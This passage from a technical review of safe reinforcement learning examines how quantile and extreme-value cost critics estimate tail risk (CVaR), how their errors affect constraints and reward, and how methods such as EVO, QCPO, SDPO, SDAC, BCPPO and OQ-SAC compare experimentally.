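| Top output | CVaR with fitted shape | CVaR with ξ fixed at 0 | Top output alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.16 (exact) | 5.61 | 5.61 | 4.16 |
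| 4.96 | 11.7 | 6.93 | 4.96 |
| 3.36 | 3.44 | 4.28 | 3.36 |

When the tail's shape is fitted, a modest error in one output produces an estimate twice the true value. Using a fixed shape is much more stable, but the estimate's accuracy then depends on how well that shape was guessed.

Fitting the GPD to many sampled costs instead of three outputs leads to the same conclusion. The next table uses standard large-sample formulas for n exponential costs, with the top 10% as peaks and α = 0.01. Each entry is the variance multiplied by n.

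| Estimator | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Sample quantile or tail average | 99 | 199 |
| GPD with fitted shape | 63 | 188 |
| Exponential tail (ξ fixed at 0) | 62 | 118 |

Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the tail reduces the variance of the VaR estimate by about a third, but it barely reduces the variance of the CVaR estimate unless the GPD's shape parameter is set by something other than the data. The lower CVaR variance therefore comes mostly from an assumption about the shape, and if that assumption is wrong, the fit replaces noise with model error.

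### EVO

In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add a GPD model of the cost tail to CPO. Their method, EVO, makes trust-region updates from on-policy data, but it also reuses older samples to fit the tail and in a replay scheme that favours extreme rewards and costs. It constrains a high quantile of cost, not CVaR, and fits the GPD to sampled costs instead of using a quantile critic.

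EVO sets the threshold at the mean cost and adds the fitted excess quantile q_H to it:

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_C]+q_H\le d .$$

The first two terms approximate the new policy's mean cost. As written, only the advantage term depends on the new policy, so the fitted tail works as a safety margin and the gradient is still that of mean cost. If d is 25 and q_H is 10, the mean cost has to stay below 15.

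The theorem behind the GPD fit applies to high thresholds, and the mean is a low one. The earlier policy incurs cost 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, so its mean is 10 and every excess is 90, which no GPD describes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and normal costs are close together, because the threshold then isn't high enough. They suggest using a nonlinear transformation to widen the differences before fitting.

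They also state that EVO has lower variance than quantile regression, but the proof doesn't support this. It applies the variance formula for an ordinary sample quantile to both methods, with the same number of samples N. For the exponential cost, with a threshold at level 0.9 and a target level of 0.95, the formula gives 1/N for EVO and 19/N for quantile regression. But only a tenth of the samples exceed the threshold, so EVO's variance should be 10/N. If the threshold is also a sample quantile, its variance adds 9/N, bringing the total to 19/N, the same as for quantile regression. A GPD can reduce variance through its assumed shape, as in the table above, but the proof doesn't use that shape.

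Older samples could supply more peaks. EVO corrects them for the change in policy by multiplying each old cost by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. This preserves the mean but distorts the tail. Suppose the old policy took a dangerous action 20% of the time, at a cost of 100, and the new policy takes it 10% of the time. The correction halves the cost to 50 but leaves its frequency at 20%, so CVaR at α = 0.1 comes out as 50 when it should be 100. Keeping the cost at 100 and halving the sample's weight would avoid this error.

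The zero-violation claim is narrower than it sounds. Gao and colleagues prove that

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d-q_H+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}D_{TV}\Big],$$

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state and D_TV measures how far its action probabilities have moved. If q_H exceeds the last term, the new policy's expected cost meets the limit. The result says nothing about CVaR or about single episodes. It also requires an update that satisfies the constraint above with exact values, and a q_H that holds for the new policy. The margin can be large too: with γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and an average D_TV of 0.01, q_H has to exceed about 20, a fifth of the highest possible cost return if each step costs at most 1.

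On eight simulated robot tasks, with six seeds each and a cost limit of 25, EVO quickly reached the safe region and then kept its average cost under the limit. It ranked first in seven of the tasks on a combined score of reward and violation rate. A version with a constant margin in place of the fitted tail also met the constraint but earned less reward, which is decent evidence that adapting the margin helps. Without older samples, the fit became overly sensitive to single extreme values. None of the baselines was a quantile critic, so the variance claim is also untested in practice.

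### QCPO, an earlier on-policy version

An earlier method, QCPO, fitted a tail to a quantile critic. Jung, Cho and colleagues built it on PPO with a Lagrange multiplier in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). QCPO limits the probability that the cost return exceeds a threshold, which amounts to a VaR limit.

The tail model comes from large-deviation theory, which describes how fast the probability of rare outcomes falls. The rate for a cost return is hard to derive, so Jung and colleagues assume a form for it, which gives a Weibull tail:

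$$P(Z>x)=e^{-(x/b)^{k}} .$$

QCPO uses two networks to predict the Weibull tail's parameters, b and k, for each state, and trains them to fit the critic's highest outputs. At k = 1 the tail is exponential, and at k = 2 it falls about as fast as a normal distribution's. In extreme-value theory, every Weibull tail has shape parameter ξ = 0, so QCPO in effect fixes ξ at 0, while EVO estimates it.

QCPO needs the Weibull density to compute its gradient. Under some conditions, a state's quantile is close to a weighted average of the next states' quantiles, rather than their plain average. Each next state's weight is its Weibull density at the cost that would bring the total exactly to the current quantile. The full derivation assumes deterministic dynamics and a smooth cumulative distribution that keeps rising over all positive costs. Discounted costs of 0 or 1 per step violate the second assumption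 because their total has an upper limit.

On three robot tasks with a threshold of 15 and ten seeds, QCPO kept the share of episodes above the threshold near its targets of 10% and 20%. PPO with a mean-cost limit ended near 35%. WCSAC, an off-policy method that models cost with a normal distribution and limits its CVaR, missed its target in two of the three tasks. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the normal approximation, which is plausible, but WCSAC also differs from QCPO in its base algorithm and constraint.

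Fitting a tail to the critic's outputs can't recover information missing from those outputs. In the 50-step chain with a 1% risk per step, the critic outputs 32 zeros, which provide no information for fitting a tail.

### Deleting quantiles

Truncation addresses a bias that the policy introduces. An off-policy actor is trained to choose actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost. If two actions both cost 50 but the critic predicts 45 for one and 55 for the other, the actor picks the first. It therefore tends to select actions whose reward the critic overestimates and whose cost the critic underestimates, and bootstrapping passes those errors back to earlier states.

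Truncated quantile critics, a 2020 method for rewards, pool the outputs of several critics at the next state, sort them and delete the highest few before building the targets. COX-Q, the off-policy method in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, does the same for rewards but deletes the lowest outputs for costs. Deleting the highest cost outputs would make the underestimate worse and could remove a rare accident from the targets.

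If truncation deletes the lowest fraction δ of a distribution, the worst fraction α of what remains is the worst (1−δ)α of the original, so CVaR averages over a smaller part of the tail. For the policy with 10% of episodes at 100, deleting the lowest fifth raises CVaR at α = 0.2 from 50 to 62.5.

COX-Q deletes five values in its velocity tasks. Its five cost critics have 25 outputs each, so δ is 5/125 = 0.04 if the five values are deleted from the whole pool. Deleting that fraction once raises the exponential cost's CVaR at α = 0.05 only from 4.00 to 4.04, but every backup repeats the deletion. If that cost arrives at the end of 50 predictable, cost-free steps, without discounting, critics that represented each distribution exactly would estimate the CVaR at the start as 6.04. The added caution therefore depends on δ and the length of the episode, neither of which has much to do with the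 size of the bias it is supposed to cancel. Truncation also doesn't correct the estimate for the 1% chain, because deleting some of the zeros leaves the other zeros in place.

There is little evidence for cost truncation on its own. COX-Q's test costs in the velocity tasks fell well below the budget, which the paper attributes partly to truncation, but its ablations changed the exploration rule and kept the truncated critics. In the navigation tasks, where goals and costs are sparse, COX-Q uses no truncation because too much can slow learning. Early in training on these tasks, the pooled critics underestimated cost and the policies exceeded the limit. The bias later shrank to about zero.

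These tests are all off-policy, and the case for truncation is weaker on-policy. PPO estimates advantages from the actions it sampled and doesn't search for actions to which the critic assigns a low cost, so there is less selection bias to correct. SDPO is an exception because it takes gradients through the critic. In other on-policy methods, deleting low cost estimates would mostly make the policy more cautious and reduce its reward.

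### Comparing several critics

An ensemble is a set of critics trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Their predictions should be similar where data are plentiful, but they spread out where data are thin because the starting weights matter more there. A wide spread is therefore a possible sign that the estimate rests on too little data, which a single critic's output doesn't reveal.

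With quantile critics, the usual method computes a mean m_i and a standard deviation s_i across critics at each level, and then takes CVaR from

$$m_i-b\,s_i\qquad\text{or}\qquad m_i+b\,s_i .$$

If two critics' estimates differ by the same amount at every tail level and give CVaRs of 40 and 60, then at b = 1 the lower version gives 40 and the upper gives 60. With a limit of 50, the action looks acceptable only under the lower version.

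ORAC, the off-policy method by McCarthy and colleagues, uses the lower version, and only to choose exploratory actions. This corrects a different error, in which the critic overestimates the cost of an unfamiliar route and so keeps the policy from trying it. In a small maze with a cost limit of 5 at α = 0.05, a short route usually cost 2 but sometimes 20, and a long route always cost 4. When the cost of 20 had a probability of 10%, WCSAC found the long route in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%. At 15%, WCSAC found it in 60% of runs and ORAC in 100%.

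The gains were smaller on harder tasks. In a building-energy simulation, ORAC's average reward was −1,299, compared with −1,418 for WCSAC, and both kept CVaR at α = 0.05 under the limit of 720. On a robot button-pressing task, CVaR at α = 0.25 was 12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for WCSAC, both above the limit of 10. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration.

COX-Q also explores with the lower cost estimate, but it shortens an exploratory step when the critics' mean prediction would put the cost over the limit. In three driving simulations, it had between 1,123 and 1,794 unsafe events while collecting data, compared with 3,215 to 3,837 for a version of ORAC with the same kind of critics. That comparison used one training run per method. For the constraint, COX-Q's navigation version uses the upper bound, computed from the worst half of cost outcomes. This addresses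 underestimation more directly, but it didn't prevent the early violations.

### When critics agree and are wrong

Disagreement reveals only errors that differ between critics, and many of the errors described in earlier sections are the same in every critic. If a batch contains no accidents, every critic trained on it learns to predict none. In the 1% chain, every 32-output critic would round the risk down to 0, so an ensemble of any size would show no disagreement. Sharing targets makes this worse. COX-Q's critics all learn from the same pooled targets, and the paper warns that their highly correlated gradients may suppress disagreement in unfamiliar situations.

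Hou and colleagues ran the most careful test, using the expected-cost critics of their on-policy BCPPO, all trained on one shared bootstrapped target. They froze 15 trained policies and trained new critics on data with one region removed, either the 20% of data with the largest observations or the top 20% along a random direction. They trained control critics on the same number of samples drawn from all regions.

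They then measured how well disagreement identified the removed region in new episodes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For large observations, the score was 0.753 with the region removed and 0.585 in the control. For the random direction, it was 0.670 against 0.571. Most of the gain remained when they compared against critics trained on deliberately noisy targets, so the disagreement reflected missing data and not just noise.

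Disagreement was a much worse indicator of errors. Across more than 223,000 steps from the original policies, its rank correlation with the size of the prediction error was −0.03, and its score for identifying the largest tenth of errors was 0.52, close to chance. The shared target is probably part of the reason. Removing the large observations made disagreement track error better when the new critics trained on Monte Carlo targets, but made no clear difference when they trained on bootstrapped targets.

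Penalizing disagreement between the critics also reduces reward wherever they differ for harmless reasons. In shorter BCPPO runs with five seeds per task, adding the penalty on an object-pushing task lowered the mean CVaR of per-step cost from 0.550 to 0.515 and the return from 0.80 to 0.15. On a button-pressing task, the penalty raised both. The differences in CVaR were small compared with the variation between seeds.

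## How does an error in the critic become a violated constraint or lost reward?

None of these corrections removes the critic's error entirely. An estimate that is too low lets the policy exceed its cost limit, and one that is too high makes the policy give up reward to be safer than the limit requires. The damage depends on the size of the error and on where the estimate enters the update.

### From quantile error to safety margin

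Let e(u) be the critic's error in the u-quantile for one state and action, and let δ be the root-mean-square of e over all levels. CVaR averages the quantiles above level 1−α, so its error is the average of e over those levels. Keswani and colleagues bounded this error with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the integral of a product of two functions by the integrals of their squares. Here the two functions are |e| and the constant 1:

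$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big|\le\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}|e(u)|\cdot 1\,du\le\frac1\alpha\sqrt{\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}1\,du}\;\sqrt{\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}e(u)^2\,du}\le\frac{\sqrt\alpha\,\delta}{\alpha}=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt\alpha}.$$

The last inequality holds because the squared error in the tail cannot exceed the squared error over all levels.

With δ = 2 and α = 0.1, the CVaR estimate can be wrong by up to 6.3. To guarantee a limit of 25, the algorithm therefore has to keep the estimate below about 18.7. The margin grows quickly as the tail gets thinner:

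| Tail fraction α | Largest CVaR error for δ = 2 | Highest estimate that guarantees a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 22.2 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 18.7 |
| 0.05 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

Even without a margin, a limit on estimated CVaR bounds the true CVaR more tightly than a limit on estimated mean cost does. In the α = 0.1 case, the true CVaR is at most 31.3 if the CVaR estimate is at most 25. With the same limit on only the estimated mean, the true mean could be 27, and a non-negative cost with that mean could have a CVaR as high as 270.

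The bound is exact only when all of the error lies in the tail and has the same size and sign at every level there. If the critic is wrong by 2 at every level of the distribution, δ is still 2 but the CVaR error is at most 2, so a margin of 6.3 wastes at least 4.3 units of the budget. Errors of opposite sign within the tail also partly cancel. However, too few levels, too few samples and bootstrapping all tend to produce errors near the top of the distribution, where the bound is closest to exact. A root-mean-square error computed over the tail levels alone would be more informative than δ, because the CVaR error cannot exceed it.

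In practice δ is unknown, because computing it requires the true quantiles. Keswani and colleagues give this as one reason for using the original limit in SL-SAC without a margin, and note that the bound is a worst case. They also argue that δ stays small because the critic's quantile Huber loss soon falls to a low value. But a low loss is weak evidence of a small δ, because the loss compares the critic with targets that contain its own predictions. In the 50-step chain with a 1% risk per step, a critic that outputs 0 everywhere has an average pinball loss of only 0.005, but its δ at the start is 0.86 and its CVaR error at α = 0.1 is 2.05.

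### Where the estimate enters the update

A reward critic can be quite inaccurate and still improve the policy, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a cost critic's estimate needs to be more accurate, because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit. An error of 2 may be harmless when the estimate is far from the limit, but it can reverse the update when it is close.

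SDPO's log barrier weights the safety gradient by 1/(h(d−ρ)), where ρ is the critic's CVaR estimate and d is the limit. With a limit of 25 and a true CVaR of 24, the gap d−ρ should be 1. If the critic outputs 20, the gap becomes 5 and the safety gradient is five times too weak. If the critic outputs 24 when the true CVaR is 20, the gradient is five times too strong, which reduces reward.

An estimate above 25 leaves the logarithm undefined, even if the true CVaR is within the limit. The gradient formula in Zhang and Weng still returns a number, but with the wrong sign. At an estimate of 26, for example, the factor d−ρ is −1, so the formula pushes the policy towards a higher CVaR.

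**Lagrange multiplier.** When the critic also sets the multiplier λ, the usual update is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\rho-d)\big),$$

where η is a step size. If the true CVaR is 30 and the critic outputs 22, λ falls in proportion to 3 when it should rise in proportion to 5. The penalty weakens while the policy is violating the constraint. If the critic is always 8 too low, λ stops changing only when the estimate reaches 25, which means a true CVaR of 33. A constant bias therefore passes into the constraint in full. If the critic is 8 too high, the policy settles at 17 and leaves a third of its budget unused.

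Wu and colleagues observed this failure in SAC-Lag, an off-policy method that limits mean cost. They compared its critic's estimates with discounted costs from 100 test episodes and found that the critic severely underestimated cost while the policy exceeded the limit. Replacing the estimate with an ensemble's upper bound improved constraint satisfaction. However, overestimating cost shrinks the set of policies that count as safe and can exclude the best one.

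Another remedy is to measure the critic's offset and subtract it. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) did this in an off-policy method with a mean-cost limit. If the critic's predictions average 30 over a batch of states and recent episodes have an average discounted cost of 20, the method subtracts 10 from every prediction before checking which actions are safe. Liu and colleagues call this correction a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and amounts of remaining time. A CVaR version would have to measure the offset from the few tail episodes available. Correcting only the mean would leave the tail estimate wrong whenever the critic's mean and tail errors differ.

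Suppose the critic estimates the current CVaR at 20 when it is 27, and the limit is 25. The constraint then allows a trust-region step to raise CVaR by up to 5 when the step should lower it by at least 2, so unsafe policies count as feasible. In SDAC, the off-policy method by Kim and colleagues, a low estimate can prevent a needed recovery step. A high estimate can trigger recovery for a safe policy, and the updates then stop optimizing reward until the estimate falls.

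Measuring the current policy's cost from complete episodes removes much of this problem, because the critic only has to predict the change in cost. Small errors still matter because, in a CPO-style constraint, the predicted change in mean cost is the average cost advantage divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.05 in the advantage shifts the predicted cost by 5.

QR PPO normalises the cost advantage and tail estimate together. This subtracts the batch mean, so an error that is the same for every action cancels out. For example, if a batch contains three actions with equal cost advantages and tail costs of 40, 50 and 60, the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. They stay the same if the critic underestimates all three tail costs by 20.

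Errors that differ between actions do not cancel. If the critic outputs 30 instead of 60 for the costliest action and is correct for the other two, the costliest action receives the lowest value of the three, and PPO makes it more likely relative to the others. The rescaling also does not remove an error that is shared by all actions in one state but absent in other states, and this error adds noise to the update.

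The multiplier λ then determines how much these values affect the policy update. Hou and colleagues tested this in BCPPO, an on-policy method. They made two copies of each saved policy, then updated one with the penalty for critic disagreement and the other without it. For four policies with λ = 0, the two copies were identical after the update. For five with λ above zero, the penalty made heavily penalised actions slightly less likely, with an average rank correlation of −0.12.

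### Why policies drift towards underestimated actions

A critic whose errors average to zero can still make a policy unsafe. Suppose ten actions all have a CVaR of 20, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the ten estimates averages 15.4, so if the policy picks the action with the lowest estimate, the critic underestimates that action's CVaR by 4.6 on average. The underestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so it is worse for the upper quantiles, whose estimates are usually the noisiest.

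Cost critics tend to underestimate costs in practice. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested critics from CPO and a PID Lagrangian method, two on-policy algorithms that limit expected cost. They compared the critics' predictions with average discounted costs over 1,000 episodes and found that the predictions were consistently and significantly too low across several tasks.

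They attribute the bias to selection, but their theoretical argument covers algorithms that minimise the critic's output directly, either by choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost or by following the critic's gradient. CPO and PPO do not do this. A critic that lags behind an increasingly risky policy would also underestimate cost. The measurements are therefore better evidence that the bias exists than that selection causes it.

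Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, adds an extra cost near states where the previous policy incurred cost, and adjusts its size using costs from sampled trajectories. With MICE, the critic's bias moved close to zero and violations fell. Raising every estimate by the same amount doesn't correct the critic's ranking of states and actions. When they replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3.

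On-policy data limits the selection of actions whose cost the critic underestimates, because the next batch includes the actual costs of the actions taken. PPO also keeps each update small, so the policy usually gets new data before it shifts far toward such an action. If an action always incurs a cost of 2 and the critic predicts 0, the error is visible the first time the policy takes it.

Rare costs weaken this correction. Suppose an action costs 100 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise, which gives the same mean of 2. Each episode has one decision, each batch has 20 episodes, and the policy initially chooses this action 10% of the time. If that probability grows by 20% per update, the policy chooses the action in just over half of episodes after nine updates. By then it has chosen the action about 42 times, and there is a 43% chance that the cost of 100 has never occurred, in which case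 every batch so far would have supported the critic's low estimate.

On-policy data also corrects underestimated costs more readily than overestimated ones, because the policy takes an action more often when its cost is underestimated and less often when it is overestimated. After one unlucky accident, the policy may avoid a good action before enough safe outcomes have brought the action's estimated upper cost quantiles back down. This can cause a lasting loss of reward that does not show up as a constraint violation.

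### Letting complete episodes set the multiplier

A mixed design uses complete episodes to decide how strongly to penalise cost and the critic to decide which actions to penalise. SL-SAC, which is off-policy, keeps a window of recent episode costs and updates its multiplier by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\text{recent episodes}]-d)\big).$$

The critic's own CVaR appears only in the policy loss, multiplied by λ. Keswani and colleagues chose this design because WCSAC takes its multiplier from the critic. If WCSAC's critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and the policy violates the constraint.

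They also proved that the CVaR of the episode costs in the window is never below their mean, so a few high-cost episodes can raise λ when using the mean would lower it.

In the mixed design, a constant critic bias is harmless because adding the same number to every prediction does not change the gradient. The design can also compensate for errors of scale. If the critic halves every difference between actions, the safety gradient is too weak, so violations continue and λ rises until the penalty is strong enough. But if the critic ranks actions wrongly, a larger λ pushes the policy harder towards the wrong actions.

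Sampling noise in the episode-based CVaR estimate also affects the multiplier. With a window of 20 episodes and α = 0.05, one high-cost episode determines the estimate until it leaves the window or a worse one replaces it. A longer window reduces the noise but includes episodes from older policies. An on-policy version could avoid those by using only the latest batch, but it would have few tail episodes. SL-SAC's experiments used α = 0.5, the worst half of episodes, which is much easier to estimate than the worst 5%.

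An ablation of SL-SAC shows that errors in the cost critic can affect safety even when the critic does not set the multiplier. SL-SAC trains its reward critics with an optimiser that adds random noise to each update to help exploration, but trains its cost critic with an ordinary optimiser. Keswani and colleagues tried the noisy optimiser on the cost critic in three tasks that limit a simulated robot's speed, and training became less stable. On Walker2d, the policy was not consistently safe late in training, and on HalfCheetah, cost estimates oscillated more and converged more slowly.

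Keswani and colleagues conclude that the noise made the CVaR estimates inaccurate and led to constraint violations. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the training curves without comparing the estimates with true CVaRs. The multiplier used real episode costs in both versions, so the critic could have caused the violations only by influencing the policy's actions, which also affected the data the critic later learned from.

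Tetteh and Fleming tested the same division of work in an off-policy method with a 32-quantile critic, using the CVaR of the worst 10% of recent episodes to set the multiplier. They ran nine configurations, with one seed each, on two navigation tasks with many hazards and a cost budget of 25. As the penalty grew, reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above roughly 130 on one task and between 200 and 420 on the other. This could happen if the multiplier kept rising while the critic failed to identify safer actions, but methods without a quantile critic failed in the same way. Tetteh and Fleming suggest the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to complete the task.

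## Do quantile critics do better than sampled episodes in experiments?

The closest on-policy comparison is in BCPPO, from August 2026, where Hou and colleagues also trained two PPO variants that find the cost tail in different ways. QR PPO reads it from a quantile cost critic with 32 outputs and adds it to the cost advantage. CPPO has no quantile critic. It adds up the cost C of each sampled episode, finds the empirical VaR, and multiplies the ordinary cost advantage A_c of each step by a weight:

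$$A_c^{\mathrm{tail}}=A_c\cdot\min\Big(\frac{\mathbf{1}\{C\ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\}}{\alpha},\;w_{\max}\Big).$$

At α = 0.05, steps from the worst 5% of episodes get a weight of 20, or w_max if that is lower, and all other steps get a weight of zero. The name and idea come from *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022), which tested CPPO on simulated robots, but Hou and colleagues wrote their own version.

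Each of the two methods was trained on three navigation tasks (Goal1, Button1 and Push1) and two tasks in which a legged robot moves forward (Hopper and Ant), with five seeds per task and a million steps per run. Cost is averaged over the steps of each episode. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over seeds.

| Task | Limit on mean cost rate | Return, QR PPO | Return, CPPO | Worst-5% cost rate, QR PPO | Worst-5% cost rate, CPPO |
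|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 | 0.65 | 9.96 ± 9.46 | 17.10 ± 6.36 | 0.349 ± 0.554 | 0.053 ± 0.074 |
| Button1 | 0.65 | 18.60 ± 2.07 | 14.16 ± 4.57 | 0.416 ± 0.257 | 0.275 ± 0.093 |
| Push1 | 0.65 | 0.32 ± 0.40 | 0.19 ± 0.94 | 0.282 ± 0.336 | 0.284 ± 0.145 |
| Hopper | 0.0159 | 533 ± 197 | 607 ± 134 | 0.011 ± 0.001 | 0.009 ± 0.001 |
| Ant | 3.4 | 797 ± 135 | 910 ± 235 | 0.123 ± 0.238 | 0.067 ± 0.067 |

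CPPO had a lower tail cost than QR PPO on four of the five tasks, and on Goal1, Hopper and Ant it also had a higher return. On Button1, QR PPO earned more reward but had a higher tail cost, and on Push1 the two tail costs were nearly equal. BCPPO, which has no quantile critic, had a lower average tail cost than QR PPO on all three navigation tasks (0.173, 0.254 and 0.198). These results do not favour the quantile critic and are weak evidence against it.

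### Why the comparison settles little

Most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between seeds. On Goal1 the difference in tail cost is 0.296, with a standard error of about 0.25. The five QR PPO runs averaged 0.349. If none had exceeded 0.65, their standard deviation could be at most about 0.36. The published value is higher, so at least one run must have had a tail cost above 0.65. Four runs near 0.1 and one near 1.3 would roughly reproduce the published figures, in which case a single bad run explains the gap. If the true differences on Goal1 and Button1 are as large as the measured ones, detecting either with 80% probability would take about 30 seeds per method.

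The gap on Hopper is small but looks more reliable, since it is twice the standard deviation of either method. To see what it means, we have to look at the cost function. Hou and colleagues replaced the tasks' own safety costs with a synthetic one:

$$c(s,a)=c_a\lVert a\rVert^2+c_b\,\mathbf{1}\{\lVert o(s)\rVert>15\}.$$

The first term penalizes large actions slightly. The second adds 5 or 10 whenever the length of the observation vector o(s) exceeds 15, which need not correspond to any physical danger. On Hopper, the final BCPPO policies never triggered the second term in 100 test episodes. The final QR PPO and CPPO policies probably didn't either, because their worst episodes cost hardly more than their average ones (0.011 against 0.010 for QR PPO, and 0.009 against 0.008 for CPPO). The most reliable difference in the table therefore probably reflects how hard the robot pushes its joints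 and has little to do with rare accidents.

The cost limits were also too loose to test the estimators. QR PPO's and CPPO's average cost rates and average tail costs were below the limit on every task. On Ant, even the highest-cost method of the six on-policy methods averaged 0.652 against a limit of 3.4. If QR PPO and CPPO share BCPPO's controller, the multiplier on cost falls to zero on Ant and both become the same reward-only PPO. Any difference between them on that task would then be mostly chance. Their Ant policies were also poor. PPO with a mean-cost limit, in a different implementation, earned more than four times as much reward under the same limit.

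CPPO's sampled tail is also questionable. A navigation episode lasts 1,000 steps, and CPPO's updates used batches of 1,024 steps, or 256 in some runs, so each batch held about one episode or a fraction of one. The worst 5% of a one-episode sample is that episode. Unless CPPO pools costs across batches, every step therefore gets the same weight, and the method reduces to a mean-cost update with a larger coefficient. The navigation experiments may therefore have compared a quantile critic with a method that had no tail estimate.

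The batch sizes cause another problem on Button1 and Push1, where the results for both methods combine seeds run with two different optimiser settings. The setting with 256-step batches takes more than ten times as many gradient steps on the same amount of data. Hou and colleagues list this as a limitation of their comparison.

The final measurement is also coarse, because each policy's tail cost is its single worst test episode out of 20. An accident that happens in 2% of episodes would be missing from two thirds of such tests. Hou and colleagues used the same 20 test seeds for every policy, which removes some of the luck in comparing methods, but the test still misses any accident that those seeds don't produce. They also published no comparison of QR PPO's predicted CVaR with the CVaR of its episodes, so the results don't show whether its critic was accurate.

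### Earlier tests of SDPO and SDAC

In 2021, Zhang and Weng compared an on-policy quantile critic with a sampling method under the same CVaR constraint. They generated random decision problems with 1,000 states and 10 actions, in which each action leads to one of seven possible next states and earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1. Episodes lasted 100 steps. The constraint required the average discounted reward over the worst 10% of episodes to be at least 51. The quantile-critic method, SDPO, estimated this average from an IQN. The sampling method, PD-CVaR, used Chow and Ghavamzadeh's 2014 policy-gradient algorithm and had no critic.

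Over ten runs, both methods reached the bound and SDPO reached it faster. Both ended with slightly less total reward than unconstrained PPO. When Zhang and Weng ran the trained policies for 1,000 episodes, both constrained methods did much better than PPO in the worst tenth of episodes.

SDPO's speed is a real advantage, but its quantile critic may not be the cause. SDPO also used PPO's clipped updates and advantages computed from a critic, which also reduce noise in the reward gradient. PPO with an ordinary critic and a sampled CVaR would have been a fairer baseline.

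In these problems, the tail was also easy to constrain and estimate. By a rough calculation, a policy that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward would average about 58, and about 57 in the worst tenth of episodes. A good enough policy would therefore meet the bound of 51 without any tail estimate, so a method that learned reward faster could meet the constraint sooner for that reason alone. Rewards that vary mildly over 100 steps add up to a roughly bell-shaped total, which is much easier for a quantile network to fit than a cost that is usually 0 and occasionally 100.

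Zhang and Weng left sampling methods out of their robot tests in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, arguing that methods without a critic would not be competitive. SDPO beat IPO, the same barrier method with ordinary critics, on reward, learning speed or both in every environment. This suggests that distributional critics can help on-policy training in general, perhaps through better reward estimates. But the tests limited expected cost, so they don't evaluate the critics' CVaR estimates.

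Zhang and Weng's stock-trading test did constrain the CVaR of reward, at tail fractions of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and compared SDPO only with unconstrained PPO. SDPO met the constraint and PPO did not. The constraint curves for the three tail fractions were so similar that they plotted only the average, although the stricter settings earned less profit.

In SDAC's best-known result, from 2023, the next-best method had 1.78 times as many constraint violations during training as SDAC did. Kim and colleagues tested the methods on four Safety Gym tasks with five seeds each. SDAC is off-policy, and in these experiments it constrained a mean-plus-standard-deviation substitute for CVaR at α = 0.25.

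Part of that reduction comes from the stricter limit. CPO, one of the baselines, limits only the mean, so its cost can exceed the threshold in many individual episodes. When SDAC, too, limited the mean, its cost settled almost exactly at the threshold on three tasks and above it on the fourth. Two baselines did limit risk, OffTRC (an earlier trust-region method) and WCSAC (which also learns a cost distribution), but no baseline estimated CVaR from sampled episodes.

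SDAC also differs from its baselines in its training targets and policy update. In Kim and colleagues' component test, described earlier, the distributional critics raised reward rather than lowering cost, and larger values of λ in the targets reduced violations. The 1.78-fold figure is therefore a result for the whole algorithm. SDAC also required more computation, taking 8.0 hours to train on one navigation task, compared with 2.6 for CPO.

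### Off-policy results from 2026

Tetteh and Fleming (October 2026) provided the most direct off-policy evidence. They tested each policy for 100 episodes, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. On PointGoal1, a navigation task with many hazards, they tried four ways of strengthening the constraint. The first used a 32-quantile critic. The second kept an ordinary cost critic but set its multiplier from the cost tail of the last ten training episodes. The third gave the policy its remaining budget as an input, and the fourth switched the policy to avoiding hazards in states where a violation looked likely.

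All four families failed in the way already described for the quantile critic. A larger penalty destroyed the reward but left the cost of the worst 10% of episodes above about 130. None of the 17 policies tested to the common standard met the budget. On PointButton1, the second navigation task, both the quantile critic and the multiplier based on sampled tails failed. Across 38 configurations, each run with a single seed, the quantile critic showed no sign of an advantage.

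Tetteh and Fleming built OQ-SAC, an off-policy method that combines quantile cost critics with optimistic exploration. Their main comparison is with two methods that limit mean cost, the off-policy SAC-Lagrangian and the on-policy PPO-Lagrangian. Each entry below gives the return, then the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
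| HalfCheetah | 2868 / 0 | 3255 / 597 | 3146 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant | 2656 / 0.9 | 2909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1617 / 10.7 | 1273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 358 | −0.2 / 475 | 5.5 / 297 |
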